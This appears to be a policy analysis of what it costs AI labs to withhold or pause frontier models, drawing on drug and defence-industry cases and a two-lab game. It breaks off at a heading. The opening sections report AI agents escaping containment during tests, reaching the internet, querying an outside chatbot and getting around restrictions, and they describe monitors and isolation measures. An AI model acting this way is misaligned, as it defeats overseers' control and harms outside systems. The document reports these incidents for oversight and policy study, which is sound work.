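Unreleased models caused some of the year's most serious incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face in July. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an account of OpenAI's disclosures, reports that a research model OpenAI never planned to release was mainly responsible for the break-in. The model was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

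OpenAI was testing the model's hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart, but they used an internal software service as a message board and reached the internet through it. The service became unstable and went down on 4 July. OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day, and later called it a "warning shot". A promise not to release the model would not have prevented the incident, because it happened during internal testing.

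The episode took place during a test that prompted the model to hack, so it is weaker evidence about how models behave in ordinary work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that models from Anthropic and Meta also reached real organisations during evaluations, and the same caution applies to those cases.

OpenAI's next escape came on 20 September, during a more routine task. An agent learning to use search found a gap in the training network's settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the work. The agent did little harm, but it got out after OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening its containment.

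In July, OpenAI described failures by a new model it had given to staff for long tasks, and said it had suspended their access. A monitor that checks each action separately can miss a harmful plan made up of harmless steps, so the company rebuilt its safeguards to examine the whole sequence. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for suspending access and describing the problem in detail. But he argued that a model that gets around restrictions to finish a task has a fundamental fault, and that making such incidents rarer does not fix it.

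According to Axios, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute concluded in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were emerging earlier, during development.

Most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from the labs, which decide how much to publish. None of the published cases was a disaster, but they show that containment at a leading lab failed more than once in three months.

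### Would releasing the model expose its faults?

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from these incidents, that wider use makes models safer. OpenAI's experience in July supports them. Its staff found failures that the company's tests had missed, and the company turned those failures into new tests. Models that did better on the new tests then behaved more safely in real use. If a few thousand employees can find such failures, millions of customers should find more. Outsiders also found the weakness that led to Fable 5's suspension.

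*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post written during the summer's delays, argues that delaying a model's public release is risky unless the lab also delays development and internal use. A lab that delays only the release can keep using the model to build a stronger one, while everyone else has less warning of what is coming.

But relying on customers to find faults is risky. If a model is good enough at hacking, the first person to get around its safeguards could do great harm before the lab responds. Customers also see only some of the faults that matter. An accounting firm, for example, would not discover that a model tampers with training data, because the model has no access to training data there.

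A lab can find some of the faults that public use would expose by letting in outside testers, as Anthropic did when METR spent eleven weeks in the company. It can also use the months before release as what Delaney and Acharya call an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders use the model to fix weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. Project Glasswing worked this way. The argument that use exposes faults is therefore stronger against permanent secrecy than against a delay.

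### What does containment involve?

OpenAI has published the most about the work of keeping internal models safe. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to sell. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety.

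Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the first round of upgrades was not enough. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it investigated the chatbot escape. It added two independent barriers to prevent another escape. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that by late October the company had decided to give frontier models no internet access during training.

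In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's whole approach. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It restricts what each model can access, separates the work from the underlying machines and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. It also has groups of its strongest models continually try to break out so that staff can find gaps. A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whatever program the researcher is running.

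A model can't stay isolated once employees start using it for their daily work. It can then reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and its internal Slack messages. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this a large change in risk and requires a safety review first. The company tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, and it monitors everything the model does for staff. Classifiers block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, as they do for the public. A lab that withholds a model but lets its staff use it avoids only the further testing and policing that a public launch requires.

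OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, adopted in April 2025, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The company warned in August that Astra might reach that level for hacking. OpenAI's leaders can reject their safety advisers' recommendations, though a board committee oversees those decisions.

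OpenAI also wants written safety arguments before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments like those that aviation and nuclear power companies make. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as an aspiration, partly because nobody can fully predict how each more capable model will behave. Aircraft makers can predict much better how a new wing will perform.

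Anthropic took longer to slow down. In August it argued that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report as support. An earlier Anthropic risk report lists automatic monitoring of how staff use Claude Code, checks on proposed changes to the company's software, and security controls for model parameters.

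Some of Anthropic's precautions have taken little time. It set aside 24 hours for an alignment review before giving staff wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview. The training delay it disclosed to investors was much longer. The delay apparently affected pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, because the spokesperson who answered Mills mentioned postponing that stage for security work.

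### How much does an idle fortnight cost?

Monitoring is the easiest of these costs to estimate. OpenAI puts it at roughly 20 percent of the inference computing being monitored, though the figure varies considerably between workloads. In the earlier example of 3,000 researchers, running the agents cost the lab between $270 million and $720 million a year. Monitoring all of that use at 20 percent would add $54 million to $144 million a year. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass monitoring costs directly to customers, according to eWeek, and a withheld model has no customers to charge.

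Stopping work can cost far more, because a lab's computing bills keep arriving. OpenAI has not published its contracts, but Anthropic's give an idea of the scale. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for computing in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, so if the bills arrive evenly, its payments for two weeks come to:

**$70.7 billion × 14 ÷ 365 = $2.7 billion**

The company would waste that much only if it switched off all its machines, including those that serve customers. About 27 percent of its computing spending in the first half of the year went to serving customers. If that share hasn't changed, halting all research and training would leave $2.0 billion of capacity idle.

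A real pause stops less than that. If work on the most capable models takes half of a lab's research computing, which is a guess, stopping it would free about $1 billion of capacity over the fortnight. The lab could use much of this for other work, as OpenAI did with about 85 percent of the computing it freed by restricting Astra in August.

| What stops for two weeks | Payments for idle machines |
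|---|---|
| Everything, including service to customers | $2.7 billion |
| All research and training | $2.0 billion |
| Half of research and training, with no machines reassigned | $1.0 billion |
| Half of research and training, with 85 percent of the machines reassigned | $150 million |

The last row is probably closest to the cost of a short, partial pause. The true cost could be higher, because the reassigned machines may do less valuable work and a fault in the containment system could stop the other models too. None of the four sums includes any relief from suppliers.

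The lab may lose more from the delay than from the idle machines. Prorated to two weeks, the three-month delay described earlier costs $110 million to $150 million in gross profit, not counting any customers who leave. If the pause delayed all of Anthropic's future cash flow by two weeks, the company's $1.5 trillion value would fall by about $6.5 billion, according to the formula used to value it. With $249 billion in cash, Anthropic could afford many such pauses. OpenAI would find them harder to afford because it depends more on new investment.

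Better security could eventually cost much more than monitoring does. Delaney and Acharya think level 5 protection would be too expensive for any single company. Fully isolated networks also slow research and may put off staff who are used to working openly. A lab that spends heavily on fixing shared software protects its competitors too, so each lab has some reason to leave the work to others.

Anthropic has warned that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic accident, and that warning applies whether or not the model responsible was on sale. If an internal model caused such an accident, the company would have to pay uninsured claims itself, and the victims would bear whatever it could not pay.

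### Which laws cover internal use?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use most explicitly. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each must publish a safety framework that explains how it secures unreleased parameters and how it manages catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. By default, each also sends California's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months.

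Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Critical safety incidents are defined narrowly. They include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception, if this deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An escape that hurts nobody, like the one in September, might not qualify.

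Singer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that California's law relies on companies to design their own precautions and gives officials ways to check them. They think the state still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, so the framework it requires also covers internal use. However, developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

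Labs can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, including before it goes on sale. They must also protect its parameters and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act's fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover from the previous year. For Anthropic in 2026, the maximum would be about $138 million.

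The EU AI Act has a gap for withheld models because its duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. Its preamble excludes a model used purely for internal processes if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A lab could argue that the Act does not cover a research model it never sells. That argument would be weaker if the model wrote much of the software the lab sells in Europe, and no court has settled the question.

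OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

None of the three sets of rules requires a lab to ask permission before using a model internally, although some bills before Congress would give officials more power over development. Even the lowest two-week cost in the table is 150 times California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

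## How have drug and defence companies paid for products they shelved or restricted?

Drug companies and weapons makers have worked for decades under rules that can take a finished product off the market or limit who may buy it. Most of the companies described here avoided serious financial trouble, but one went bankrupt ten months after regulators approved its first drug.

### Merck and Vioxx

On 30 September 2004 the American drug company Merck stopped selling Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller, worldwide. Merck had been running a trial of 2,600 patients to see whether the drug also prevented growths in the bowel. After 18 months of treatment, patients taking Vioxx began to have more heart attacks and strokes than those taking a placebo.

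Merck (2004) presented the withdrawal of Vioxx as its own choice. Its chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, said the company could probably have kept selling the drug with a new label. But a lawyer who was suing Merck told Reuters, "If they could have kept it on the market, they would have." Gilmartin's account gained some support in February 2005, when advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted 17 to 15 that the drug's benefits justified selling it.

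Vioxx brought in $2.5 billion in 2003, about 11 percent of Merck's sales. CNN/Money's *Merck yanks arthritis drug Vioxx* (2004) reported that the company's shares fell nearly 27 percent in a day. The drop erased $25 billion of market value, equal to ten years of Vioxx sales at the 2003 rate, so investors were probably worried about lawsuits as well as lost revenue.

The withdrawal hurt Merck's finances much less than its share price. Merck's *2004 Annual Report* puts the immediate cost of withdrawing Vioxx at $726 million before tax, for returned pills, written-off inventory and the recall. Merck also lost $700 million to $750 million of sales in the fourth quarter. Its total sales for the year still rose 2 percent, to $22.9 billion. Sales of its asthma and osteoporosis drugs grew by $1.1 billion, while sales of painkillers and anti-inflammatory drugs fell by $0.9 billion. The full-year figures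 make the withdrawal look a little less damaging than it was, because Vioxx was off the market for only one quarter of 2004.

Merck generated $8.8 billion of cash from its operations that year and held $13.8 billion in cash and investments against $6.9 billion of debt. Two rating agencies lowered its credit rating, but it could still borrow $1 billion for ten years at 4.75 percent the following February.

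The legal bills came later and were larger. Merck (2007) agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American claims over heart attacks and strokes linked to Vioxx. It had already set aside about $1.9 billion for its defence. Analysts had expected a settlement of up to $25 billion, according to California Healthline's *Merck Reaches $4.85B Vioxx Settlement To End Thousands of Lawsuits*, and the $4.85 billion equalled about nine months of profit.

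Merck paid another $950 million to end criminal and civil cases over how it had promoted Vioxx. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion* describes allegations that Merck's representatives made misleading statements about Vioxx's effects on the heart. Merck also agreed to pay $830 million to people who had bought its securities (Merck, 2016). These sums come to about $8.5 billion over 12 years, slightly less than the cash Merck's operations produced in 2004.

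Nearly all of Merck's $8.5 billion bill came from having sold Vioxx to some 20 million Americans. Withdrawing the drug probably reduced the bill, since each further month of sales would have added patients who could sue. An AI lab that withholds a model before release avoids most claims of this kind, so Merck's total overstates what withholding would cost a lab.

Merck's shareholders recovered about 3 percent of what the shares lost on the day of the withdrawal through their settlement. Anthropic's investors could sue if its prospectus misled them, and they might recover a larger share because buyers in a public offering have an easier case to prove.

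### Lotronex

Glaxo Wellcome, a British drug company, began selling Lotronex in the United States in March 2000 as a treatment for irritable bowel syndrome in women. By 10 November the FDA had reviewed 70 serious reactions to it, including 49 cases of bowel damage from reduced blood flow and 21 of severe constipation (FDA, 2000). The agency also had five reports of deaths among patients taking the drug. On 28 November FDA officials met the company to discuss restricting distribution of Lotronex or withdrawing it, and Glaxo chose withdrawal the same day.

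Glaxo lost very little revenue by withdrawing Lotronex. A month later it merged with another company to form GlaxoSmithKline, whose *Final Results* (2001) shows that Lotronex had earned £36 million in 2000, about 0.2 percent of the two companies' combined drug sales. Glaxo's shares still fell 4.4 percent. California Healthline's *Glaxo Pulls Lotronex from Market* reports that experts had expected the drug to become a "$1 billion seller". Investors had already priced in those future sales, and they value a lab's next model in much the same way.

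Patients lost more than the company did. The FDA acknowledged that other treatments might not give enough relief from a condition that can be severely incapacitating, and many patients asked for the drug back. The FDA allowed it back on the market in June 2002. According to BioCentury's *FDA finds a way for Lotronex* (2002), the agency had never before let a company resume selling a drug withdrawn for safety reasons.

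Under the new terms, FDA (2002) limited Lotronex to women with severe symptoms who had tried conventional treatment without success, and doctors had to enrol in a programme before prescribing it. A later version of the rules required patients to sign a form acknowledging the risks and allowed pharmacists to fill only prescriptions that carried the programme's sticker. Anthropic's vetting of customers for Mythos 5 is broadly similar.

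Lotronex never became a large product. Few doctors prescribed it after its return, and GlaxoSmithKline sold the American rights in 2007, as PharmaTimes' *GSK sells rights to old IBS drug Lotronex to Prometheus* (2007) reported. The FDA eased the rules in 2016 and has since ended the special programme, because the rate of serious reactions had stayed stable. FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information* adds that the number of patients has kept falling and that there are now other treatments. A company may have lost its customers by the time its restrictions are lifted. GlaxoSmithKline could absorb the lost sales because it had £18 billion of other sales.

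### Achaogen

In June 2018 the FDA approved Zemdri, an antibiotic for complicated urinary tract infections. It was the only drug that Achaogen, a small Californian biotech company, had to sell. Doctors try to save new antibiotics for infections that older ones cannot cure, because bacteria become resistant to a drug as people use it. This good medical practice kept Zemdri's sales down, and nobody compensated Achaogen for the lost sales.

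Achaogen's antibiotic Zemdri earned $0.8 million between its launch in July 2018 and the end of the year, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Antibiotics biotech hits the wall in difficult times for market* (2019). Achaogen lost $186 million that year, and its cash fell from $164 million to $31 million, enough for two months at that rate of loss. The company cut its staff from 230 to about 40, but by the end of January 2019 it had $92 million in assets and $120 million in debt, BioPharma Dive reported. It filed for bankruptcy that April.

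Caution about resistance only partly explained the drug's tiny sales. BioPharma Dive attributes them to the drug's limited approval, which left few patients eligible. Achaogen had also spent heavily on a launch that could not soon earn the money back. *Current economic and regulatory challenges in developing antibiotics for Gram-negative bacteria* describes a similar company, Tetraphase, which also won approval for an antibiotic in 2018. Its market value had peaked at $1.8 billion, and its owners sold it in 2020 after heavy losses.

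Regulators and doctors, not Achaogen, restricted Zemdri. They had good reasons, but the company's shareholders, lenders and employees bore the losses. After Achaogen went bankrupt, the Indian company Cipla bought the rights to the drug outside China. Hogan Lovells (2020), a law firm that worked on the bankruptcy, reports that a Chinese company paid $4.5 million for the rights in China. A bankrupt lab's models would probably find a buyer too, and the new owner might be less willing to withhold them.

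### Paying for antibiotics by the year

Britain has tried to fix this problem with a pilot scheme, which *Antibiotic Resistance and the Return to a Pre-Antibiotic Era* describes as a test of paying for access to an antibiotic instead of the volume sold. The reasoning is that an antibiotic is worth having available even in a year when it isn't needed. Two earlier policy reviews had concluded that a market based on sales will always pay too little for drugs that doctors should use sparingly.

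The pilot's payments began in July 2022 and covered two antibiotics, one from Pfizer and one from the Japanese company Shionogi. The National Health Service in England pays each company a fixed £10 million a year, however much of the drug its hospitals use. To set the fee, the government's health economists estimated what each drug was worth to the whole population, including the value of having it ready for an outbreak and of slowing resistance to other antibiotics. A later version of the scheme covers the whole United Kingdom and pays between £5 million and £20 million a year, depending on how a drug scores.

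Under this arrangement the health service decides how sparingly to use the drug, and taxpayers bear the cost. The company no longer has a reason to push doctors to prescribe more. The fee is too small to support a company on its own, but Pfizer and Shionogi both have plenty of other products. Achaogen would have needed about 14 payments of £10 million to cover its 2018 loss, so many other countries would have had to pay as well.

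### Shelving one drug to protect another

Merck and Glaxo gave up sales for the sake of safety, but a company can also shelve a product because doing so is profitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company earns $1 billion a year from an old drug and buys a start-up with a promising new one. The new drug would earn $500 million a year, $400 million of it from patients who switch from the old drug. Launching it would add only $100 million a year, which may not justify the cost of the remaining trials. An owner with no competing drug would gain the full $500 million and would probably go ahead with the trials.

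In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Cunningham, Ederer and Ma looked for this behaviour in the records of more than 16,000 drug projects. They compared acquisitions where the buyer already had a drug that treated the same kind of disease in the same way with acquisitions where it did not. The overlapping projects had a rate of continued development of 13.4 percent, against 17.5 percent for the others. Any acquisition can disrupt research, and some projects fail because the drug is bad, but neither is a reason to expect overlapping projects to do worse.

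If the whole difference comes from buyers who killed projects outright, the share of overlapping acquisitions that were killings is:

**1 − (13.4 ÷ 17.5) = 23 percent**

Overlapping deals made up just under 23 percent of the acquisitions, so about 5.3 percent of the total were killer acquisitions. The estimate rises to 7.4 percent when acquired projects are compared with projects that nobody bought, which continued more often. The pattern was strongest where the buyer had few competitors and many years left on its own patents. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the size at which companies must notify the US competition authorities.

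The evidence of motive comes from averages, so it cannot show that any particular buyer shelved a drug to protect its sales. The study does show that shelving is profitable only when the owner already sells the product that the new one would replace and nobody else is free to make the new one.

AI labs fit only half of that description. A new model does take customers from the same lab's older models, but rivals' new models take far more, so shelving the new model would do little to keep those customers. Buying a rival lab and shutting down its model would not work well either, because the researchers could leave and build another model.

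### A fighter with one permitted buyer

The F-22 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin built for the US Air Force. Congress banned its export in the 1998 defence budget, mainly to protect the technology that hides the aircraft from radar. Japan, Australia and Israel showed interest in the F-22, but none could buy it.

The Air Force had originally planned to buy 750 of the aircraft. It ended up with 187 for operational use and took delivery of the last in 2012. The programme cost about $67.3 billion, of which $32.4 billion went on development and testing. That part of the bill hardly depends on how many aircraft leave the factory, so the cost per aircraft rises as the order shrinks:

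**Development cost per aircraft = $32.4 billion ÷ number built**

The cost per aircraft is $43 million when spread over 750 aircraft and $173 million when spread over 187. Adding the cost of building each aircraft brings the second figure to about $360 million.

The export ban explains only a small part of this increase. If Japan had bought 40 aircraft, the development cost would have fallen to about $143 million each, not counting the cost of designing an export version. The Pentagon's own cuts mattered far more. It bought fewer aircraft because the Cold War ended, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan required other equipment, and the newer F-35 competed for the same money. But foreign orders might have kept the line open after 2009, when the defence secretary, Robert Gates, decided to end production. In 2017 the Air Force estimated that restarting the line and building another 194 aircraft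 would cost about $50 billion.

Lockheed Martin could live with one permitted buyer because that buyer had paid for the development. The Air Force used a cost-plus contract, under which the government covers a contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee:

**Payment = allowable costs + fee**

In the simplest version, the fee is fixed in advance. If a contractor agrees a fee of $80 million for a project it expects to cost $1 billion, and the work costs $1.2 billion, the government pays $1.28 billion. US law caps this fee at 15 percent of the estimated cost for research and development and 10 percent for most other work. If the government cancels the project for its own reasons, it still pays the costs so far and usually part of the fee.

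The contractor therefore gives up the chance of a very large profit to be protected from a very large loss. It also has less reason to control its costs. The F-22's development contract tied the fee to the government's judgement of Lockheed's performance. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office found that the company had received 91 percent of the available fee even though the programme was late and over budget.

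Northrop had no such contract for the F-20, another American fighter, which it developed in the early 1980s largely with its own money. It intended to sell the aircraft to US allies, but needed Washington's permission for every sale. The government refused to let Taiwan buy the F-20, and it allowed other countries to buy the F-16, a rival that the US Air Force already flew. Northrop gave up in 1986, after spending about $1.2 billion and selling none. The company survived because it had other work, including the government's contract for the B-2 bomber.

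### Compensation for secret inventions

The United States can also stop an inventor from selling an invention the government did not fund. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the head of a defence agency can ask the patent office to keep an application secret if publishing it might harm national security. The inventor then receives no patent and may not disclose the invention. A secrecy order lasts for up to a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly, and about 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. An inventor who breaks one can be fined, imprisoned for up to two years and denied any right to the patent.

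Under the Act, once the patent office confirms that it would have granted the patent, the inventor can claim compensation for the damage the order has caused and for any use the government has made of the invention. If the two sides cannot agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest.

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 cost Anthropic an estimated $200 million to $270 million in sales. If the same rule had applied and the responsible agency had accepted the lower figure, the agency could have paid Anthropic $150 million at once, and the company could have sued for more.

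Inventors have found it hard to win these claims. They have to prove actual damage, and a product that has never been sold has no sales record to use as evidence. The US Court of Claims rejected a claim on those grounds in *Constant v. United States* (1980). Anthropic would have found this easier in June, because it could have shown Fable 5's sales before and after the suspension. A lab that withheld a model from the start would face the same difficulty as the inventors.

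The Act does not help labs, because it applies to patent applications and labs protect a model by keeping its parameters secret. The order against Fable 5 came under export-control law, which has no comparable compensation rule.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI labs?

Four conditions seem to have made these restrictions easier to bear. The table shows which of them each case met.

| Case | Other income | Protection from copying | Rivals under the same rules | A buyer who paid for availability |
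|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | Yes, 89 percent of sales | Yes, but Merck never sold it again | Partly | No |
| Lotronex | Yes, over 99 percent of drug sales | Yes, until 2015 | Yes | No |
| Achaogen's Zemdri | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Antibiotics in the UK pilot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| F-22 | Yes | Yes, through secrecy | Only in the United States | Yes |

Achaogen had a patent and faced the same regulator as its competitors, but it still went bankrupt. Every company that survived had other income. Five cases chosen for their interest cannot prove a rule, but the pattern makes sense because patents and equal rules protect a company's future sales without giving it the money to pay wages and rent now.

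Vioxx made up about 11 percent of Merck's sales, and Merck could replace that income slowly because its other big drugs were patented and their sales were still growing. Fable made up a similar share of spending on Anthropic's models last summer, but Anthropic would have less time to replace it because its older models lose customers within months of a competitor releasing a better one.

Merck also owed far less than Anthropic does. Its loans, bonds and leases totalled $7.2 billion, less than four months of sales, although that figure excludes ordinary supply contracts. Anthropic's computing commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Google is much more like Merck or Glaxo because it has advertising income.

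Unlike a drug company, a lab can still benefit from a product it withholds. Merck had no use for its unsold Vioxx, but a lab can use a withheld model for its own research. Unlike stored pills, however, a model in internal use can still cause harm.

**Protection from copying.** No copies of Lotronex were on sale when GlaxoSmithKline brought it back after 18 months off the market, and the first generic version did not arrive until 2015. US law also restores part of the patent time that drug companies lose to regulation. A company can extend its patent by half the time its drug spent in clinical trials plus all the time it spent under FDA review. The extension is limited to five years and cannot give the drug more than 14 years of protection after approval. If a drug spent six years in trials and one year under review after the patent was granted, its maker could claim four extra years.

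Labs have nothing like this. A rival that trains an equally good model by its own methods is free to sell it, and rivals usually catch up within weeks. Using an antibiotic sparingly also helps preserve its value by slowing resistance, whereas withholding a model does not slow its obsolescence.

Drug companies can accept strict rules partly because their competitors also need the FDA's approval to sell a drug in the United States. When Merck withdrew Vioxx, Pfizer at first seemed likely to benefit, because it sold the competing painkillers Celebrex and Bextra. But the FDA reviewed the whole group of drugs, and in April 2005 it asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra and required a stronger warning on Celebrex. The maker of the first generic version of Lotronex also had to run a restricted programme comparable to the original one.

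AI labs had no such assurance in 2026. The June order covered only Anthropic's models, although some rivals' models could find the same vulnerabilities. If a regulator restricts one lab at a time, that lab's competitors can keep selling, as Merck's competitor could on the day Merck withdrew its drug.

A government could pay a lab a fixed yearly fee to keep a model ready for cyber defence or medical research and not sell it to anyone else. To replace Fable's sales, the fee would need to be $5 billion to $7.5 billion a year, around 200 times the most that Britain pays for an antibiotic. Defence budgets are a better comparison. The F-22 programme cost an average of about $3.4 billion a year over the two decades from 1991, so a fee for one AI model would be large but conceivable.

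The government would struggle to judge what a withheld model was worth. Health economists can estimate how many infections an antibiotic will cure, but the value of a withheld model depends on how soon another company sells an equally capable one. Once that happened, the government would be paying for something available more cheaply elsewhere. Such a fee would also reward a lab for building a model too dangerous to sell, unless the government set conditions on what it would pay for.

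A cost-plus contract would solve the lab's cash problem more completely. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter. If 73 percent of that went to research and training, as in the first half of the year, a full year of research and training at that rate would cost about $29 billion. The government could reimburse all of it and add the maximum fixed fee of 15 percent, or $4.3 billion.

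Anthropic's investors would strongly object to a fee of $4.3 billion a year. On the assumptions used earlier to value the company, that fee is worth about $48 billion, or roughly 3 percent of the company's value at its offer price. They paid for the chance of enormous sales, unlike Lockheed's shareholders, who bought into a business with capped fees on much of its work. Anthropic's position is also closer to Northrop's with the F-20 than to Lockheed's with the F-22, because it developed its models with private money and now needs the government's goodwill to sell them.

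## Would it cost less if all labs held back together?

An AI lab that is the only one to withhold a model loses much of its business to rivals that keep selling. By the estimates above, a three-month delay would cost Anthropic up to $1.0 billion of gross profit if every customer came back afterwards, but up to $4.9 billion if rivals kept the lost business for another year. If the rivals delayed their models too, customers would have little reason to leave, and the cost would stay near the lower figure. It could be even lower, because a new model earns part of its revenue by taking customers from other labs.

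However, a joint delay would not lower computing bills. Investors who paid for fast growth would also be disappointed if every lab stopped growing at the same time.

### A game with two labs

Suppose two equally strong labs, A and B, have each finished a better model and must decide whether to release it or hold it back. The table gives invented figures for each lab's profit over the next year, in billions of dollars.

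| | B releases | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| A releases | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 14, B earns 4 |
| A holds | A earns 4, B earns 14 | A earns 9, B earns 9 |

If lab B releases its model, lab A earns $10 billion by releasing and $4 billion by holding back. If B holds back, A earns $14 billion by releasing and $9 billion by holding back. A earns more by releasing in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both release and earn $10 billion each. Compared with that outcome, holding back costs a lab $6 billion if it does so alone and $1 billion if both do.

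Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. The table fits that description only when the models are dangerous, because otherwise the labs earn more if both release. Suppose each release carries a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost each lab $200 billion, an expected loss of $2 billion per lab. Each lab then expects $6 billion if both release and still earns $9 billion if both hold. But a lab that releases alone expects $12 billion, so each is still tempted to release.

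What A gains by releasing is:

**Gain from releasing = extra profit − A's expected accident loss from its own release − penalty**

Releasing earns A an extra $5 billion if B holds and $6 billion if B releases. After subtracting an expected accident loss of $2 billion, A still gains $3 billion or $4 billion, so a penalty above $4 billion would make holding the better choice whatever B did. A penalty between $3 billion and $4 billion would work only if each lab expected the other to hold. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and a $4 billion penalty would be 4,000 times that.

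Without a penalty, accident risk would deter both labs only if each lab's release exposed it to more than $6 billion in expected losses. Harm to other people counts toward that figure only if the law makes the lab pay for it. The argument for A holding back alone is even weaker if B's release would create the whole risk by itself, because A would then give up $6 billion without making anyone safer.

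A large lead can also change the result. If A's old model is better than B's new one, releasing might add only $1 billion to A's profit. That is less than A's expected accident loss, so A would choose to hold. Labs rarely have a lead that large, and a lab that did might win far more than $1 billion of new business by releasing its new model.

Labs face this choice again with each new model, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose two labs choose once a year, and each withholds its model until the other releases one, then releases every year after that. A lab that breaks the agreement gains $3 billion in the first year and loses $3 billion in every later year. Withholding is worth more if the lab values a dollar of next year's profit at more than 50 cents today. The agreement is harder to sustain when violations are harder to detect. If a lab can hide its violation for two years, the threshold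 rises to about 71 cents.

### How Anthropic's promise became conditional

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required stricter safeguards as its models became more capable, and implied that the company would pause training if those safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors moved ahead quickly would not help anyone. The new version still provided for a delay if Anthropic believed it was ahead of its competitors and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

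Chris Painter of METR found the change understandable but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could build up slowly without setting off an alarm. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, agrees with Anthropic that a single lab would accomplish little by pausing. He points out that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter asking all labs to pause for six months, but no lab did.

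Felstead also quotes a 2026 essay in which the Anthropic Institute said Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". The institute warned that a lab pausing alone would change which lab was ahead without creating a wider process for deciding what to do. Nobody could check in 2026 whether other developers had met Anthropic's condition, so the offer committed Anthropic to little.

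In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI itself said in a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it hoped to contribute to such work.

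Pachocki went further on 6 September, three days after OpenAI released Astra. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He hoped that labs would slow down voluntarily until shared safety standards were in place.

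### Amodei's plan for pacing

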